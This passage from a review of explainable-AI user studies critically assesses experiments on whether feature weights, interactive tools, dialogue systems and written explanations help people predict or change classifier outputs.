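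People probably learn more by editing the input. Feature weights measure contributions to one output, and people who treat them as the effects of edits can make wrong predictions, as the "not funny" example showed. People who edit the input see the effect directly. They can also choose edits that test their own beliefs about the classifier, whereas a fixed set of examples may never contradict a mistaken belief. But there are a huge number of possible edits to a review, and most have little effect, so explanations might still help people choose which to try.

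### 173 workers and two fake-review detectors

Arora and colleagues built their experiment around this idea. They recruited 173 US workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and trained two classifiers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. One was a logistic regression, which gives every word a fixed weight, and the other was based on BERT. Each worker saw only one classifier, with either one type of explanation or no explanation. Each of the seven groups had 25 people, except one that had 23 because two people were removed for breaking the rules.

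Workers did the following for each review:

1. They guessed whether the classifier's output was "genuine" or "fake".
2. They saw the output, the classifier's confidence in it and, in the training phase, highlighted words.
3. They edited the review to lower that confidence. The output, confidence and highlights updated about three seconds after each edit.
4. They stopped when the output flipped or three minutes had passed.

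Each worker saw 20 training reviews with 10 test reviews mixed in. The test reviews had no highlights, but workers still saw the classifier's output and confidence change as they edited. The two control groups never saw highlights but could edit just as freely. Workers made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so they saw the classifier's output for about 225 different texts, compared with the 16 that Hase and Bansal's participants studied.

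In an example from the paper, a worker wrongly guessed "genuine" for a complaint about rude staff and a dusty room. Changing "looked nice" to "were nice" lowered the classifier's confidence in "fake" from 98.1% to 96.8%. The highlights marked "My" and "family", which the worker could have edited next.

Workers' edits had to preserve the experience the guest described. They could change "My husband and I" to "We", but couldn't add "The staff was unfriendly". The researchers checked the edits by hand and rejected submissions that deleted half the words. Workers earned $20 for the 90-minute session, plus 10 cents for each correct guess and 20 cents for each output they flipped.

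| Classifier | Explanation in training | Simulation accuracy | Outputs flipped in training | Outputs flipped in test | Average fall in confidence in test, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | None | 53.1% | 8.2% | 15.0% | 5.9 |
| Logistic regression | Its own weights | 54.5% | 36.7% | 16.0% | 8.9 |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
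| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| BERT | Weights from a linear imitation | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| BERT | The same weights, plus cue words | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

### Guessing the output

No explanation significantly improved simulation accuracy for either classifier. Someone who can spot a fake review 60% of the time and always answers with their own opinion would score 58% under the formula for simulation accuracy, and the workers' scores are close to that. Workers may have learned very little about when the classifiers output "fake", even after seeing hundreds of outputs.

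Arora and colleagues consider this a stronger negative result than earlier ones, because workers had much more access to the classifier and because even a linear model's own weights didn't help. The way they calculated simulation accuracy weakens that claim somewhat. In both phases, workers guessed the output for each review before seeing its explanation, so the researchers pooled all 30 guesses. Guessing first prevents an explanation from giving away the answer. But workers made their first guess before seeing any explanation, and their other early guesses could reflect only a little learning.

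If an explanation made no difference at first and its benefit grew steadily to 8 points by the last review, the pooled score would rise by only 4 points. For LIME, the 95% interval for the difference from the control group runs from −5.5 to +5.4 points, so the study could easily have missed such an improvement.

The study also can't show whether people learn more from editing than from reading, because every group could edit. It compares editing with and without explanations.

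### Changing the output

The differences between explanations were much clearer in the editing task. Workers who had trained with weights and cue words from a linear model that imitated BERT flipped 31.6% of BERT's outputs in the test, compared with 12.4% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between sets of test reviews, Arora and colleagues estimated the gain at 18.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 10.8 to 26.6.

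LIME and integrated gradients didn't significantly help people flip BERT's outputs in the test. Integrated gradients did help in training, when the highlights were visible. Workers with LIME flipped fewer test outputs than the control group, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Workers did use LIME's highlights. Across the explanation types, they made roughly a third to a half of their edits to the most strongly highlighted fifth of words. LIME users chose one of these words for their first replacement 67% of the time, more often than any other group. But LIME's highlights were less useful, because editing the words it highlighted lowered BERT's confidence less than editing those highlighted by integrated gradients or the imitation.

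The evidence for the logistic regression's own weights is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. In the text, Arora and colleagues report that showing these weights lowered the classifier's confidence in the test by 3.0 points more than no explanation did, a difference they call significant at the .05 level. Their table of adjusted results gives 2.9 points, significant only at the .1 level. Its interval, from −0.2 to 6.0, includes zero, so the result is suggestive at best. In training, workers who saw the weights had flipped more than four times as many outputs as the control group, but almost none of that advantage remained once the highlights disappeared.

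### How the imitation worked

The imitation is a global surrogate of BERT, a linear model trained to reproduce BERT's outputs. The original collection had only 1,600 reviews, so Arora and colleagues downloaded about 13,700 more from TripAdvisor, ran BERT on them and trained the linear model on the results, without using any true labels. They then highlighted words according to the linear model's weights. For one of the two groups, they also listed the 20 words with the largest weights for each class. These 40 cue words were the same for every review.

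The imitation agreed with BERT on 88.2% of the downloaded reviews, but this may be weak evidence that it had learned how BERT classifies reviews. Ott and colleagues had used TripAdvisor as a source of genuine reviews, so most of the downloaded ones were probably genuine too. If BERT labelled about 90% of them "genuine", a model that always output "genuine" would agree with it about as often as the imitation did. The editing results are better evidence, because words that had no effect on BERT wouldn't have helped people flip its outputs.

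The imitation may have beaten the local explanations partly because a list of words that BERT associates with "genuine" gives people something to insert. LIME and integrated gradients score only the words already in a review, so they can suggest what to remove but not what to add. In the test, 18.2% of insertions and 17.3% of deletions involved cue words, even though the list was no longer on screen.

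The imitation's weights are also easier to apply to a new review, because the imitation always gives a word the same weight, whereas LIME might give "family" a large weight in one review and a small one in the next. Workers saw the same list with all 20 training reviews, so they had many chances to memorize it. Some may have written it down, since they took part online, in which case the test measured whether they could use the list rather than whether they remembered it.

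The list probably mattered more than the highlights. Workers who saw only the linear imitation's highlights flipped 21.3% of test outputs. Arora and colleagues write that these highlights helped in both training and the test, but the interval for the gain in flipped outputs includes zero (−0.8 to 15.4 points). No group saw a list of the words that LIME or integrated gradients weighted most heavily across many reviews. Such a list might have worked just as well, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from the linear imitation.

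### Understanding or a few useful words?

Arora and colleagues argue that the editing task is a more sensitive measure of understanding, because people can show that they know a few of a classifier's tendencies even if they can't predict its output for a whole review.

The group with cue words was the best at flipping BERT's outputs, yet its simulation accuracy was 55.7%, slightly below the control group's. If someone knew that "my" pushes BERT towards "fake" and "bathroom" pushes it towards "genuine", they still couldn't predict the output for a review containing both words, because that depends on how strong each effect is and what else the review contains. But they could lower BERT's confidence in "fake" just by deleting "my" or adding another "bathroom".

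The editing score measures whether people know which changes push the classifier's output in a given direction. That knowledge would help someone trying to get a fake review past a detector, or a developer looking for weaknesses, but it would be much less useful to someone who needs to predict which reviews the detector will flag.

Live feedback in the test also let people succeed by trial and error. The control groups flipped 12.4% and 15.0% of test outputs without seeing an explanation. In the slider task of Bin Rawshan and colleagues, people got no feedback on their edits, so they had to judge beforehand which change would work. A version of the hotel test that allowed one edit and hid its effect would be a stricter measure of what workers had learned.

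The fall in confidence is also hard to interpret as a measure of understanding, because the size of the fall from the same edit depends on the classifier's starting confidence. Classifiers like these convert a total score into a probability, and the same change in score moves the probability less when it is near 0% or 100%. In the complaint about the dusty room, the edit lowered the confidence in "fake" by 1.3 points, from 98.1% to 96.8%. If the classifier had started at 60%, the same change in score would have lowered the confidence by about 13 points and flipped the output. This doesn't favour any explanation for BERT, since the groups worked on the same reviews, but it makes comparisons between the two classifiers unreliable.

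### Interactive and static displays

Testing whether editing itself helps requires comparing people who can change the input with people who can't. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison using an invented graduate school admissions system, in which a linear model sorted applicants into four categories, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". The 199 online participants each saw one of four displays or, in the control group, a page that listed the attributes the system considered.

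Two of the displays were interactive, so participants could change an applicant's test scores or grades and see the new decision. The other two let them browse 20 fixed applicants. One display of each kind also included a chart of how the weighted attributes added up to the decision.

Participants then answered 12 questions:

- Five asked for predictions of the system's decisions, such as how it would categorize an applicant, or which of three applicants had the best chance.
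- Four asked which of several changes would help an applicant most, for instance a higher verbal score or a higher quantitative score.
- Three asked what would happen if an "unnamed attribute" increased. Cheng and colleagues hid the names so that people couldn't answer from general knowledge.

| Display | Average correct answers out of 12, with the chart | Without the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive | 7.5 | 6.9 |
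| Static | 6.0 | 5.2 |

The control group averaged 4.6 correct answers. Cheng and colleagues report that interactivity added 2.06 correct answers, but the gain calculated from their group averages is only 1.5 with the chart and 1.8 without it. They seem to have counted the control group among the people with static displays in their regression, which would inflate the difference. They also write that all four displays significantly beat the control page, but in their table they don't mark the half-point gain from the static display without a chart as significant.

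Even the smaller gain is substantial, but some of the benefit may come from extra time, since people with interactive displays spent over four minutes longer on the task. It's unclear whether the display stayed open during the quiz. The paper describes participants exploring it before completing the survey, but also refers to the time they spent using it to answer the questions. If it was open, people with the interactive version could enter the details from a question and read off the answer. Cheng and colleagues report only total scores, so we don't know how much interactivity helped people predict the system's decisions specifically.

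### Asking the system questions

Other researchers have let people type questions about a model instead of changing its input directly. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for tabular data that answers questions such as "what if they were twenty years older?" A language model translates each question into a short command. For example, a question about the three most important features for people older than 35 becomes "filter age greater than 35 and topk 3". The system then runs the command on the classifier and puts the result into a prewritten sentence.

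For questions about feature weights, TalkToModel runs several versions of LIME and SHAP on the same input. It slightly alters the features that each version ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes. It then answers with the explanation whose top features change the prediction most when altered, so users don't have to choose a method.

Slack and colleagues tested TalkToModel with 45 healthcare workers and 13 people trained in machine learning. Each participant got five questions about a diabetes classifier to answer with TalkToModel and five similar ones to answer with a conventional dashboard of charts and menus. The healthcare workers answered 86.2% of the questions with TalkToModel and got 91.8% of those right. With the dashboard, they answered 74.7% and got 66.1% of those right. If unanswered questions count as wrong, they scored about 79% with TalkToModel and 49% with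 the dashboard.

These scores measure how easily people can look up answers. One question asked for the predicted probability of diabetes if patient 293's body mass index fell by five. Participants could type the question and copy the answer without predicting it themselves. Nearly half of the healthcare workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about the most important features for one patient. To answer these, they had to find the right tab, select the patient and sort the list. Slack and colleagues conclude that TalkToModel helps people understand predictions much better than existing systems do, but they didn't test what people knew after the system was closed.

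*SimXAI* (2026) tried to improve on TalkToModel by replacing the part of the system that handles the conversation. Participants gave 227 correct answers with the new version and 138 with the original, and 80% of them preferred the new one. The result shows that a better conversational component makes information easier to find. As with TalkToModel, it doesn't show whether people can predict the model afterwards.

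In *InterroLang*, Feldhus, Wang and colleagues (2023) adapted TalkToModel to text and asked people to predict a model's output. They used BERT-type models for three tasks: detecting offensive tweets, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, and classifying remarks in a conversation. For each text, participants saw explanations one at a time in random order, including feature weights, counterfactuals and similar examples. After each explanation, they could guess the output or ask for the next one.

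Simulation accuracy was between 84% and 95% for every type of explanation, but the study's design makes these scores hard to interpret. Only six people took part, and four of them had co-written the paper. Each person worked on nine texts, which gave only 54 guesses. The explanations were about the same output that participants had to guess, so they could reveal the answer. People also saw about four explanations before each guess, and the researchers credited the guess to every explanation that the person had used and rated. A weak explanation could therefore score well because a more revealing one came before it.

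Feldhus and colleagues conclude that people predict a model more reliably after a dialogue than after a single explanation. However, the experiment had no group that was limited to one explanation or given none. Participants chose to see several explanations before they guessed, which suggests that they wanted more information but doesn't show that they needed it to predict the model.

### Predicting the model after a dialogue

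Recent experiments with interactive tools have often measured something other than how well people predict the model. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), 306 participants decided whether to approve loans after receiving advice from an AI system, and those who could discuss the advice with the system tended to rely on it more. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), people discussed explanations of image classifiers with a chatbot and then had to pick the most accurate of several classifiers.

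*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) reports a much more direct test. Participants predicted the outputs of a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, trained on some columns of the Adult income data. They first made predictions from intuition alone. They then studied cases with the model's output and explanations, and tested themselves on slightly altered versions. Finally, they predicted the outputs for the first-phase cases again, without explanations.

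Half of the participants could click on questions such as "What happens if the value of Investment Outcome is changed?" and read the answers in a chat window. The others got a written report with all the answers at once. Both groups had access to the same LIME weights, anchors, counterfactuals and what-if results, so the main difference was whether people chose which answers to read.

In the final phase, people who had asked questions predicted the model significantly better than people who had read the report (p = .004), though the groups hadn't differed significantly in the first phase. Mindlin and colleagues don't give the difference in percentage points, but their test statistic implies that a random person from the question group would outscore a random person from the report group about 65% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. This result is the best evidence here that interactivity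 improves forward simulation once the explanations are gone.

This result calls for caution because the researchers analysed only 107 of the 200 people they recruited. Among other exclusions, they removed anyone who justified a final answer with "Work Life Balance", a made-up column that had no effect on the model. The explanations consistently listed it as the least important attribute, so this rule removed people who had failed to learn that from them. If that happened more often in one group, the exclusions could have changed the difference between the groups. The groups also didn't differ significantly on the altered cases in the second phase. Asking questions seems to have been better than reading the report, but no group repeated the test without explanations, so the study can't show how much either one helped.

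Mindlin and colleagues compared the 15 people who improved most with the 15 who improved least. Those who improved most asked more often what would happen if one attribute changed, usually after finding out which attributes mattered most. This fits the idea that editing the input helps people predict a classifier, but the comparison can't show that the questions caused the improvement, because more motivated people may have both asked more and learned more. Both groups still rated the answers to these what-if questions the least useful.

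A freer conversation doesn't necessarily help more. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) compared an assistant based on an OpenAI language model with a fixed set of written questions and answers. All 42 participants saw charts of how each feature affected a model's forecasts of bike rentals. The researchers had trained the model on too little data, so that it made obvious mistakes, such as predicting higher demand in strong winds.

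Participants first practised on 16 cases with help available, then estimated the true number of rentals for new cases without it. Their average error was 99 rentals, compared with the model's 121. This error measures how well they corrected the model. They also answered eight questions testing whether they knew how the model behaved, and got about 48% right, compared with 20% for guessing.

Kruschel and colleagues found no difference between the assistant and the written answers on either measure. Each group had only about 21 people, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Participants also made only modest use of the help. The researchers plan a larger study that encourages people to use it more.

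## Explanations written in ordinary language

Most people find a sentence easier to read than a list of weights, and language models have made sentences cheap to produce. A written explanation can come from three sources:

- A program computes feature weights and puts them into words, for instance "The most important words were 'oil' and 'supply'." The reader can look for those words in a new text, but usually loses the numbers that show how much each one counted.
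- A second model studies a batch of the classifier's inputs and outputs and writes a general statement, such as "If the person is married, the output is usually 'over $50,000'." The reader can apply it to any married person, provided the pattern holds outside the batch.
- A language model explains its own answer to a question. The reader can then predict that it will apply the same reasons to a related question. But the model may not have used those reasons, and nothing in the procedure checks whether it did.

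### Rules written from ten examples

In *MaNtLE*, Menon, Zaman and Srivastava (2023) trained a language model to describe a classifier from about ten of its outputs. They started from T5-Large, a 2020 model, and used about 200,000 small synthetic classification tasks. For each task, a program generated a rule, such as "If twqk equal to no, then it is seldom fem", and table rows that followed it. T5 learned to produce the rule from the rows. The column names were nonsense words, so general knowledge did not help.

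To explain a real classifier, MaNtLE does the following:

1. Take about ten records with the classifier's outputs and write them out as text.
2. Begin one sentence for each column, such as "If education" or "If age", and let the language model finish it.
3. Apply each finished sentence to the ten records and keep the one that matches the classifier's outputs most often.

This takes far fewer runs of the classifier than LIME, which typically uses 5,000 altered copies of a record. But many patterns fit ten records by chance, and the last step favours whichever fits best. In an automatic test on four classifiers of Adult income records, the chosen sentences matched the classifier on about 75% of the records they described but only 55% to 57% of new ones, so a person who applied such a sentence to every new record would do little better than guessing.

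Menon and colleagues then ran a before-and-after test with 23 online workers, following Hase and Bansal's procedure. The classifiers used five columns of the Adult data. Workers saw explanations from MaNtLE, LIME or Anchors and predicted the classifiers' outputs for new and edited records. The first two columns of results show how often workers' predictions got better or worse. The others show average simulation accuracy before and after the explanations.

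| Explanation | Improved | Worsened | Edited records: before | After | New records: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaNtLE | 46% | 19% | 53.8% | 60.8% | 66.1% | 67.7% |
| LIME | 15% | 38% | 71.5% | 67.7% | 60.0% | 56.9% |
| Anchors | 19% | 31% | 63.1% | 55.4% | 67.7% | 63.8% |

A "case" in the 46% figure is probably a set of several predictions, such as one worker's score in one part of the test. If 46% of single predictions had gone from wrong to right and 19% from right to wrong, accuracy would have risen by 27 points, but it rose by 7.0 points on edited records and 1.6 on new ones. The percentages fit 26 sets for each explanation type, of which 12 would have improved with MaNtLE, five with Anchors and four with LIME. A set would count as improved even if the worker got only one more answer right, which makes the 46% look more impressive than the change in accuracy.

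The groups also started at very different accuracies on edited records. The MaNtLE group began close to chance and the LIME group at 71.5%, so regression to the mean would tend to raise the MaNtLE group's score and lower the LIME group's. Even after the explanations, the LIME group was more accurate on these records. The comparison between MaNtLE and Anchors on new records is fairer, because those groups started within two points of each other. MaNtLE was 5.5 points ahead there, which would be about seven answers if each score came from 130 answers. The published accuracies are consistent with that number.

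Menon and colleagues built the winning method, MaNtLE, and one of their choices probably helped it. Workers in a pilot disliked sentences that expressed low confidence, so the main study used only MaNtLE sentences with a stated confidence of at least 85%. Someone using MaNtLE on a real classifier would also get the less confident sentences. Because workers had found words like "certainly" and "seldom" hard to interpret, the researchers replaced each with a fixed percentage, which produced statements like "95% of the time, the Income is >50K if Education not equal to Dropout". The 95% here just stands for "certainly", though a reader would naturally take it as the measured rate at which the classifier gives that output.

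A separate group of 25 people, all studying for at least an undergraduate degree, rated the explanations from 1 to 5. Their overall preference averaged 3.44 for MaNtLE and 2.16 for LIME, a statistically significant difference. They found anchors informative but disliked how few cases each one covered. Some praised MaNtLE for its "layman terms", while others wanted more detail about how each column affected the output.

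The study gives some reason to think that people can use a short general statement more easily than weights. But it can't establish that MaNtLE helps, because it had 23 workers, no group that repeated the predictions without explanations, and no significance test for the prediction results.

### Feature weights put into words

Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Map Verbalization*, kept the underlying explanation the same and changed its form. They computed integrated gradients for two BERT classifiers, one that labels IMDb film reviews as positive or negative and another that sorts news articles into four topics. People saw the resulting word scores in one of these forms:

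- a heatmap, with the words coloured by score
- a template sentence, which a program filled with the highest-scoring words and phrases
- a short text by GPT-3.5, which received every word with its score in brackets, was told the classifier's output, and had to explain it

For the film reviews, they added a display of words picked out by a separately trained model, which didn't use these scores.

The ten participants had backgrounds in computational linguistics. They saw each text with its explanation and guessed the classifier's output for that same text. Seven people judged each of the 80 reviews and 120 articles.

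| Display | Reviews: accuracy | Reviews BERT got wrong | News: accuracy | News BERT got wrong | Ease of understanding, reviews (1 to 7) | Ease of understanding, news (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 90.8% | 74.5% | 79.8% | 70.2% | 4.35 | 5.02 |
| Extracted words | 85.9% | 58.4% | – | – | 4.00 | – |
| Template sentence | 87.5% | 63.9% | 79.5% | 69.4% | 4.67 | 4.90 |
| GPT-3.5 text | 94.1% | 84.7% | 77.6% | 64.5% | 5.88 | 5.77 |

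The classifier was wrong on a quarter of the reviews and nearly half of the news articles. A participant who ignored the explanations and always gave the true label would have scored 75% on reviews and about 53% on articles. People did much better than that because each explanation was about the same output they had to guess. The study had no condition without explanations, so it doesn't show how much any of the displays helped.

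GPT-3.5 had the classifier's output when it wrote its explanations, so its wording could also reveal the answer. The researchers deleted the label and close synonyms, but a sentence about what "the reviewer enjoyed" still gives away a positive output. This may be why people were most accurate with GPT-3.5's texts on reviews. On news, where the researchers removed a longer list of related words, people were slightly less accurate with GPT-3.5's texts than with the heatmap or the template. They still rated GPT-3.5's texts easiest to understand and most helpful for guessing the output.

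GPT-3.5's texts didn't always match the scores. In one, it changed "good premise" to "bad premise", and in another it named two of the lowest-scoring words as important. Feldhus and colleagues also trained a T5 model to reproduce BERT's outputs from the written explanations alone. It matched BERT on 94% of reviews and 92% of articles with the template sentences, which list the important words, compared with 81% and 69% with GPT-3.5's texts. People preferred GPT-3.5's texts, but this test used a language model rather than people to predict BERT's outputs.

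Rewriting weights as prose can't add information about the classifier. GPT-3.5 can add associations, such as a link between "oil" and business news. These may be correct even if BERT doesn't use them, so a person who expects BERT to apply them to a new article may be wrong.

### Language models that explain their own answers

When a language model explains its own answer, a reader can test the explanation with a related question. *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, a 2024 conference paper by Yanda Chen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues, established this approach, which the newer studies extend. Language models wrote the related questions, and the test measured whether an explanation of the first answer let someone infer the model's answer to the related question. Chen, Zhong and colleagues ran the test only with explanations, so they did not compare predictions made before and after seeing an explanation.

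*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) added a first round without explanations and tested both people and language models as predictors. It used yes-or-no questions that need some background knowledge. In one item, GPT-4 answered "no" when asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. Participants had to predict what it would answer if the Oscars had the size, shape and weight of standard pins.

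GPT-4's explanation gave three reasons: Oscars and pins differ in shape and weight, Oscars exist to honour acting, and the game would damage them. The follow-up removes only the first. A reader who thinks shape and weight decided the answer should predict "yes", while one who thinks the purpose of an Oscar mattered should predict "no". The explanation doesn't show which reasons would be enough on their own.

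Seven methods produced the follow-up questions. Three language models wrote some of the questions. For the rest, the researchers made controlled changes to the original question, using ideas from pragmatics, the study of how context affects meaning. The 28 participants were student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. They had to choose "yes" or "no" every time.

| How the follow-up question was made | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
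|---|---|---|
| Replace the key term with a synonym or broader term | 76% | 80% |
| Change the strength of a word, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Add one or two supporting facts | 76% | 82% |
| Reverse an assumption with an "if" clause | 36% | 40% |
| Have GPT-3.5 write it | 56% | 54% |
| Have GPT-4 write it | 46% | 47% |
| Have Llama 3.3 write it | 58% | 58% |
| All questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

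The paper describes the improvement as consistent for both people and language models, but the evidence for people is weak. Their overall change is 2 points, with no significance test, and there was almost no change on questions written by language models. Even if each row represents 100 answers per round, the gain comes from about 15 answers out of 700. Treating those answers as independent gives a rough margin of error of 5 points either way. The experiment also had no group that made a second attempt without explanations.

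People's confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their predictions were hardly more accurate, which is worrying for anyone who wants to rely on a model.

Participants' written comments suggest that an explanation can help when it mentions something relevant to the follow-up question. In answering a question about school lunches, GPT-4 had mentioned a programme that gives free or cheaper meals to eligible pupils, and one participant used this to predict GPT-4's answer to a follow-up about whether lunch was guaranteed. Explanations were less useful when the follow-up changed a condition that GPT-4 hadn't discussed. That may partly explain the low scores on reversed assumptions, where people did worse than guessing would on average. Some people also abandoned a correct prediction because of a convincing but irrelevant detail in the explanation.

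The same study also had two language models make the predictions. Explanations raised average accuracy by about 30 points for GPT-3.5-turbo and about 15 points for GPT-4.1, compared with 2 points for people. But the language models could answer "cannot guess", which counted as wrong, while people had to choose.

Counting "cannot guess" as a wrong answer exaggerates the gain. On one set of questions about GPT-4, the GPT-4.1 predictor's overall accuracy rose from 48.8% to 69.3% when it was given GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning. But it also answered more of the questions (79.9% instead of 59.1%), and its accuracy on those it answered rose by only 4.2 points. Scoring each "cannot guess" as a coin flip, as in the earlier calculation for the Anchors study, reduces the overall gain from 20.5 points to about 10.

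A 10-point gain would still be much larger than the gain for people, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole difference. On questions with two possible answers, the language models' predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. These results suggest that language models are poor substitutes for people in such tests.

### Comparing quoted evidence with a model's own reasons

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compared feature weights put into words with the reasons language models gave for their own answers. No people took part in the study. In the main test, the language model GPT-5-mini had to predict how three small language models would answer questions about encyclopedia passages. The test used 1,204 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair were about the same passage, and the explanation always concerned the answer to the first.

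The researchers found the important parts of a passage by altering its sentences and words and measuring the effect on the model's answer. They quoted the highest-scoring sentence or word in a template, or had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the evidence as a fluent sentence. The models' own explanations were either step-by-step reasoning written before the answer or a justification written afterwards. The table shows the gain in percentage points. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the model's answer exactly.

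| Explanation shown to GPT-5-mini | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important sentence, quoted | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most important word, quoted | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Evidence rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Justification after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Step-by-step reasoning did best, followed by quoted sentences. Rewriting the quotes fluently removed most of their benefit. For Llama, a random sentence from the passage produced a gain of only 4.5 points, so the choice of sentence mattered.

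But these gains may have little to do with understanding the model. The prompts for GPT-5-mini printed in the paper include the questions and the first answer but not the passage. If the follow-up question is when a hospital opened, GPT-5-mini can only guess without the passage, but a quoted sentence might contain the date. GPT-5-mini could then predict the model's answer correctly without learning anything about how the model works. The selected sentence is relevant to the first question, so it may be more likely than a random one to answer a second question about the same passage.

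A further test in the paper supports this reading. The researchers showed GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model's answers. Llama's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 24.0 points when it predicted Llama's answers and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models' answers, so about three-quarters of the benefit carried over to models that hadn't written the reasoning. The paper likewise concludes that most of the gain came from information about the task, with a smaller part specific to the model.

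A person who can read the passage would already have that information. The result shows which texts help a language model that lacks the passage, and the ranking could be different for people who have it.

### Narratives about an energy forecast

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested whether well-written explanations were useful, again with language models instead of people as judges. An XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees, forecast a French household's weekly electricity use from its use in earlier weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the forecast and its SHAP values into narratives of up to 200 words, using a method that had scored highly for clarity and coherence in earlier work. The same two models then acted as judges.

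In the first of five experiments, the judges saw a forecast and estimated whether its error was small, medium, large or very large. Lukassen and colleagues call this forward simulation, although the judges had already seen the model's output and didn't have to predict it.

With SHAP values and the model's overall error statistics, the judges were right 41.7% of the time. Adding the narrative changed this to 39.2%, a difference well within the margin of error. Both scores are lower than the 48.3% a judge would have gotten by always answering "medium", since 29 of the 60 forecasts had a medium error.

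The narrative described numbers that the judges could already see, so it gave them little new information. This is a clean test of whether prose adds anything to SHAP values when the reader is a language model. It is weaker evidence about people who can't interpret SHAP values, because they might learn something from the narrative that they couldn't get from the numbers.

In all five experiments, narratives didn't improve the judges' accuracy on any task, including predicting how the forecast would change with different inputs. Lukassen and colleagues report that narratives made the judges more confident, and that text without useful content had a similar effect. When the inputs were unlike the data the model had learned from, judges who read a narrative offering a plausible reason for the forecast appeared less likely to flag it as unreliable.

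## Text, tables and images compared

In the 2020 experiment, LIME raised simulation accuracy by 11.25 points on income records and by 0.99 points on film reviews. Only the gain on income records was statistically significant. But both gains have wide margins of error, and the difference between them could be due to chance, so the results are not enough to conclude that LIME works on tables and not on text.

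Hase and Bansal don't test that difference. The following calculation is an approximation from their published margins, not one of their results:

1. A 95% margin is about 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary between repeats of the experiment. This gives 8.83 ÷ 1.96 ≈ 4.51 for income records and 9.58 ÷ 1.96 ≈ 4.89 for reviews.
2. The difference between the two gains is 11.25 − 0.99 = 10.26 points.
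3. If the errors are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is √(4.51² + 4.89²) ≈ 6.65.
4. The difference is therefore 10.26 ÷ 6.65 ≈ 1.54 standard errors from zero, which gives a *p*-value of about .12 and an interval from about −3 to 23 points.

The result suggests that LIME helps more with income records than with reviews, but doesn't establish it. A study would need roughly three times as much data to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

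The evidence is probably weaker than a *p*-value of .12 implies, because the published margins are likely too narrow for such small groups. LIME's gap is also the largest of the five methods, and the largest of several estimated gaps tends to be an overestimate. Prototypes and the Composite method gained more on reviews than on income records. Averaged over all five methods, the advantage for income records is about 3 points, with a standard error of about 3.3 by the same approximation.

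Even a clear difference would have shown only that LIME works better for one table than for one set of reviews. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) acknowledges the same problem in a study of people's self-rated understanding. Adding explanations written by a language model to charts and heatmaps raised these ratings most for images, less for tables and least for text, but the differences were not significant. The study had five tables but only one text task and one image task, so any difference could come from the peculiarities of those two tasks rather than from the type of data.

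Research on decisions gives a different impression. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) combined results from earlier experiments and found signs that people working with a model performed better on text. But people did no better with explanations than with the model's predictions alone, so this result doesn't show that explanations work better on text.

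### Why tables might be easier

Every income record has the same 12 columns. LIME showed weights for five features in each of 16 explained records, or 80 weights in total, an average of six or seven per column. A student could therefore see how the classifier treated marital status in several records and apply that to a new one. In the reviews, the 80 weights could belong to nearly 80 different words, and a new review might contain hardly any of them.

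This would help mainly in forward tests, because in counterfactual tests people can see the weights for the input being edited. The published results pool the two kinds of test, so we can't check whether LIME's gain on income records came from the forward tests.

Researchers have tried to make the same features recur across texts, with mixed results. Schoenegger and colleagues matched each test document to one that participants had studied and that had a similar explanation, but accuracy still fell with LIME. Arora and colleagues used the same list of 40 cue words for every hotel review, which helped people flip the classifier's output but not predict it. Neither experiment included tabular data, so neither isolates the effect of recurring features.

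A word's effect also depends on the words around it, as "not" makes "not bad" positive and "not good" negative. Editing one word can therefore make the weights of the others unreliable. A table column usually keeps its meaning when another column changes, although in a neural network the effect of age may depend on occupation.

The hotel-review experiment with logistic regression comes closest to testing this explanation. Even fixed word weights didn't help people predict the output, so dependence between words can't be the only obstacle. The experiment doesn't show how much that dependence matters for more complex classifiers.

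LIME may also suit edited tables better than edited text. It changes column values in tables, as the 2020 test did, but it deletes words from text, whereas the test replaced them. Only LIME's table weights therefore come from the same kind of change that people had to evaluate. Nobody seems to have tested whether this affects people's accuracy.

The edited reviews were also often unnatural, whereas edited income records could at least describe possible people. Some probably didn't, because Hase and Bansal's program drew new values uniformly at random. It was as likely to choose a rare occupation as a common one, and it could change a husband's sex to female.

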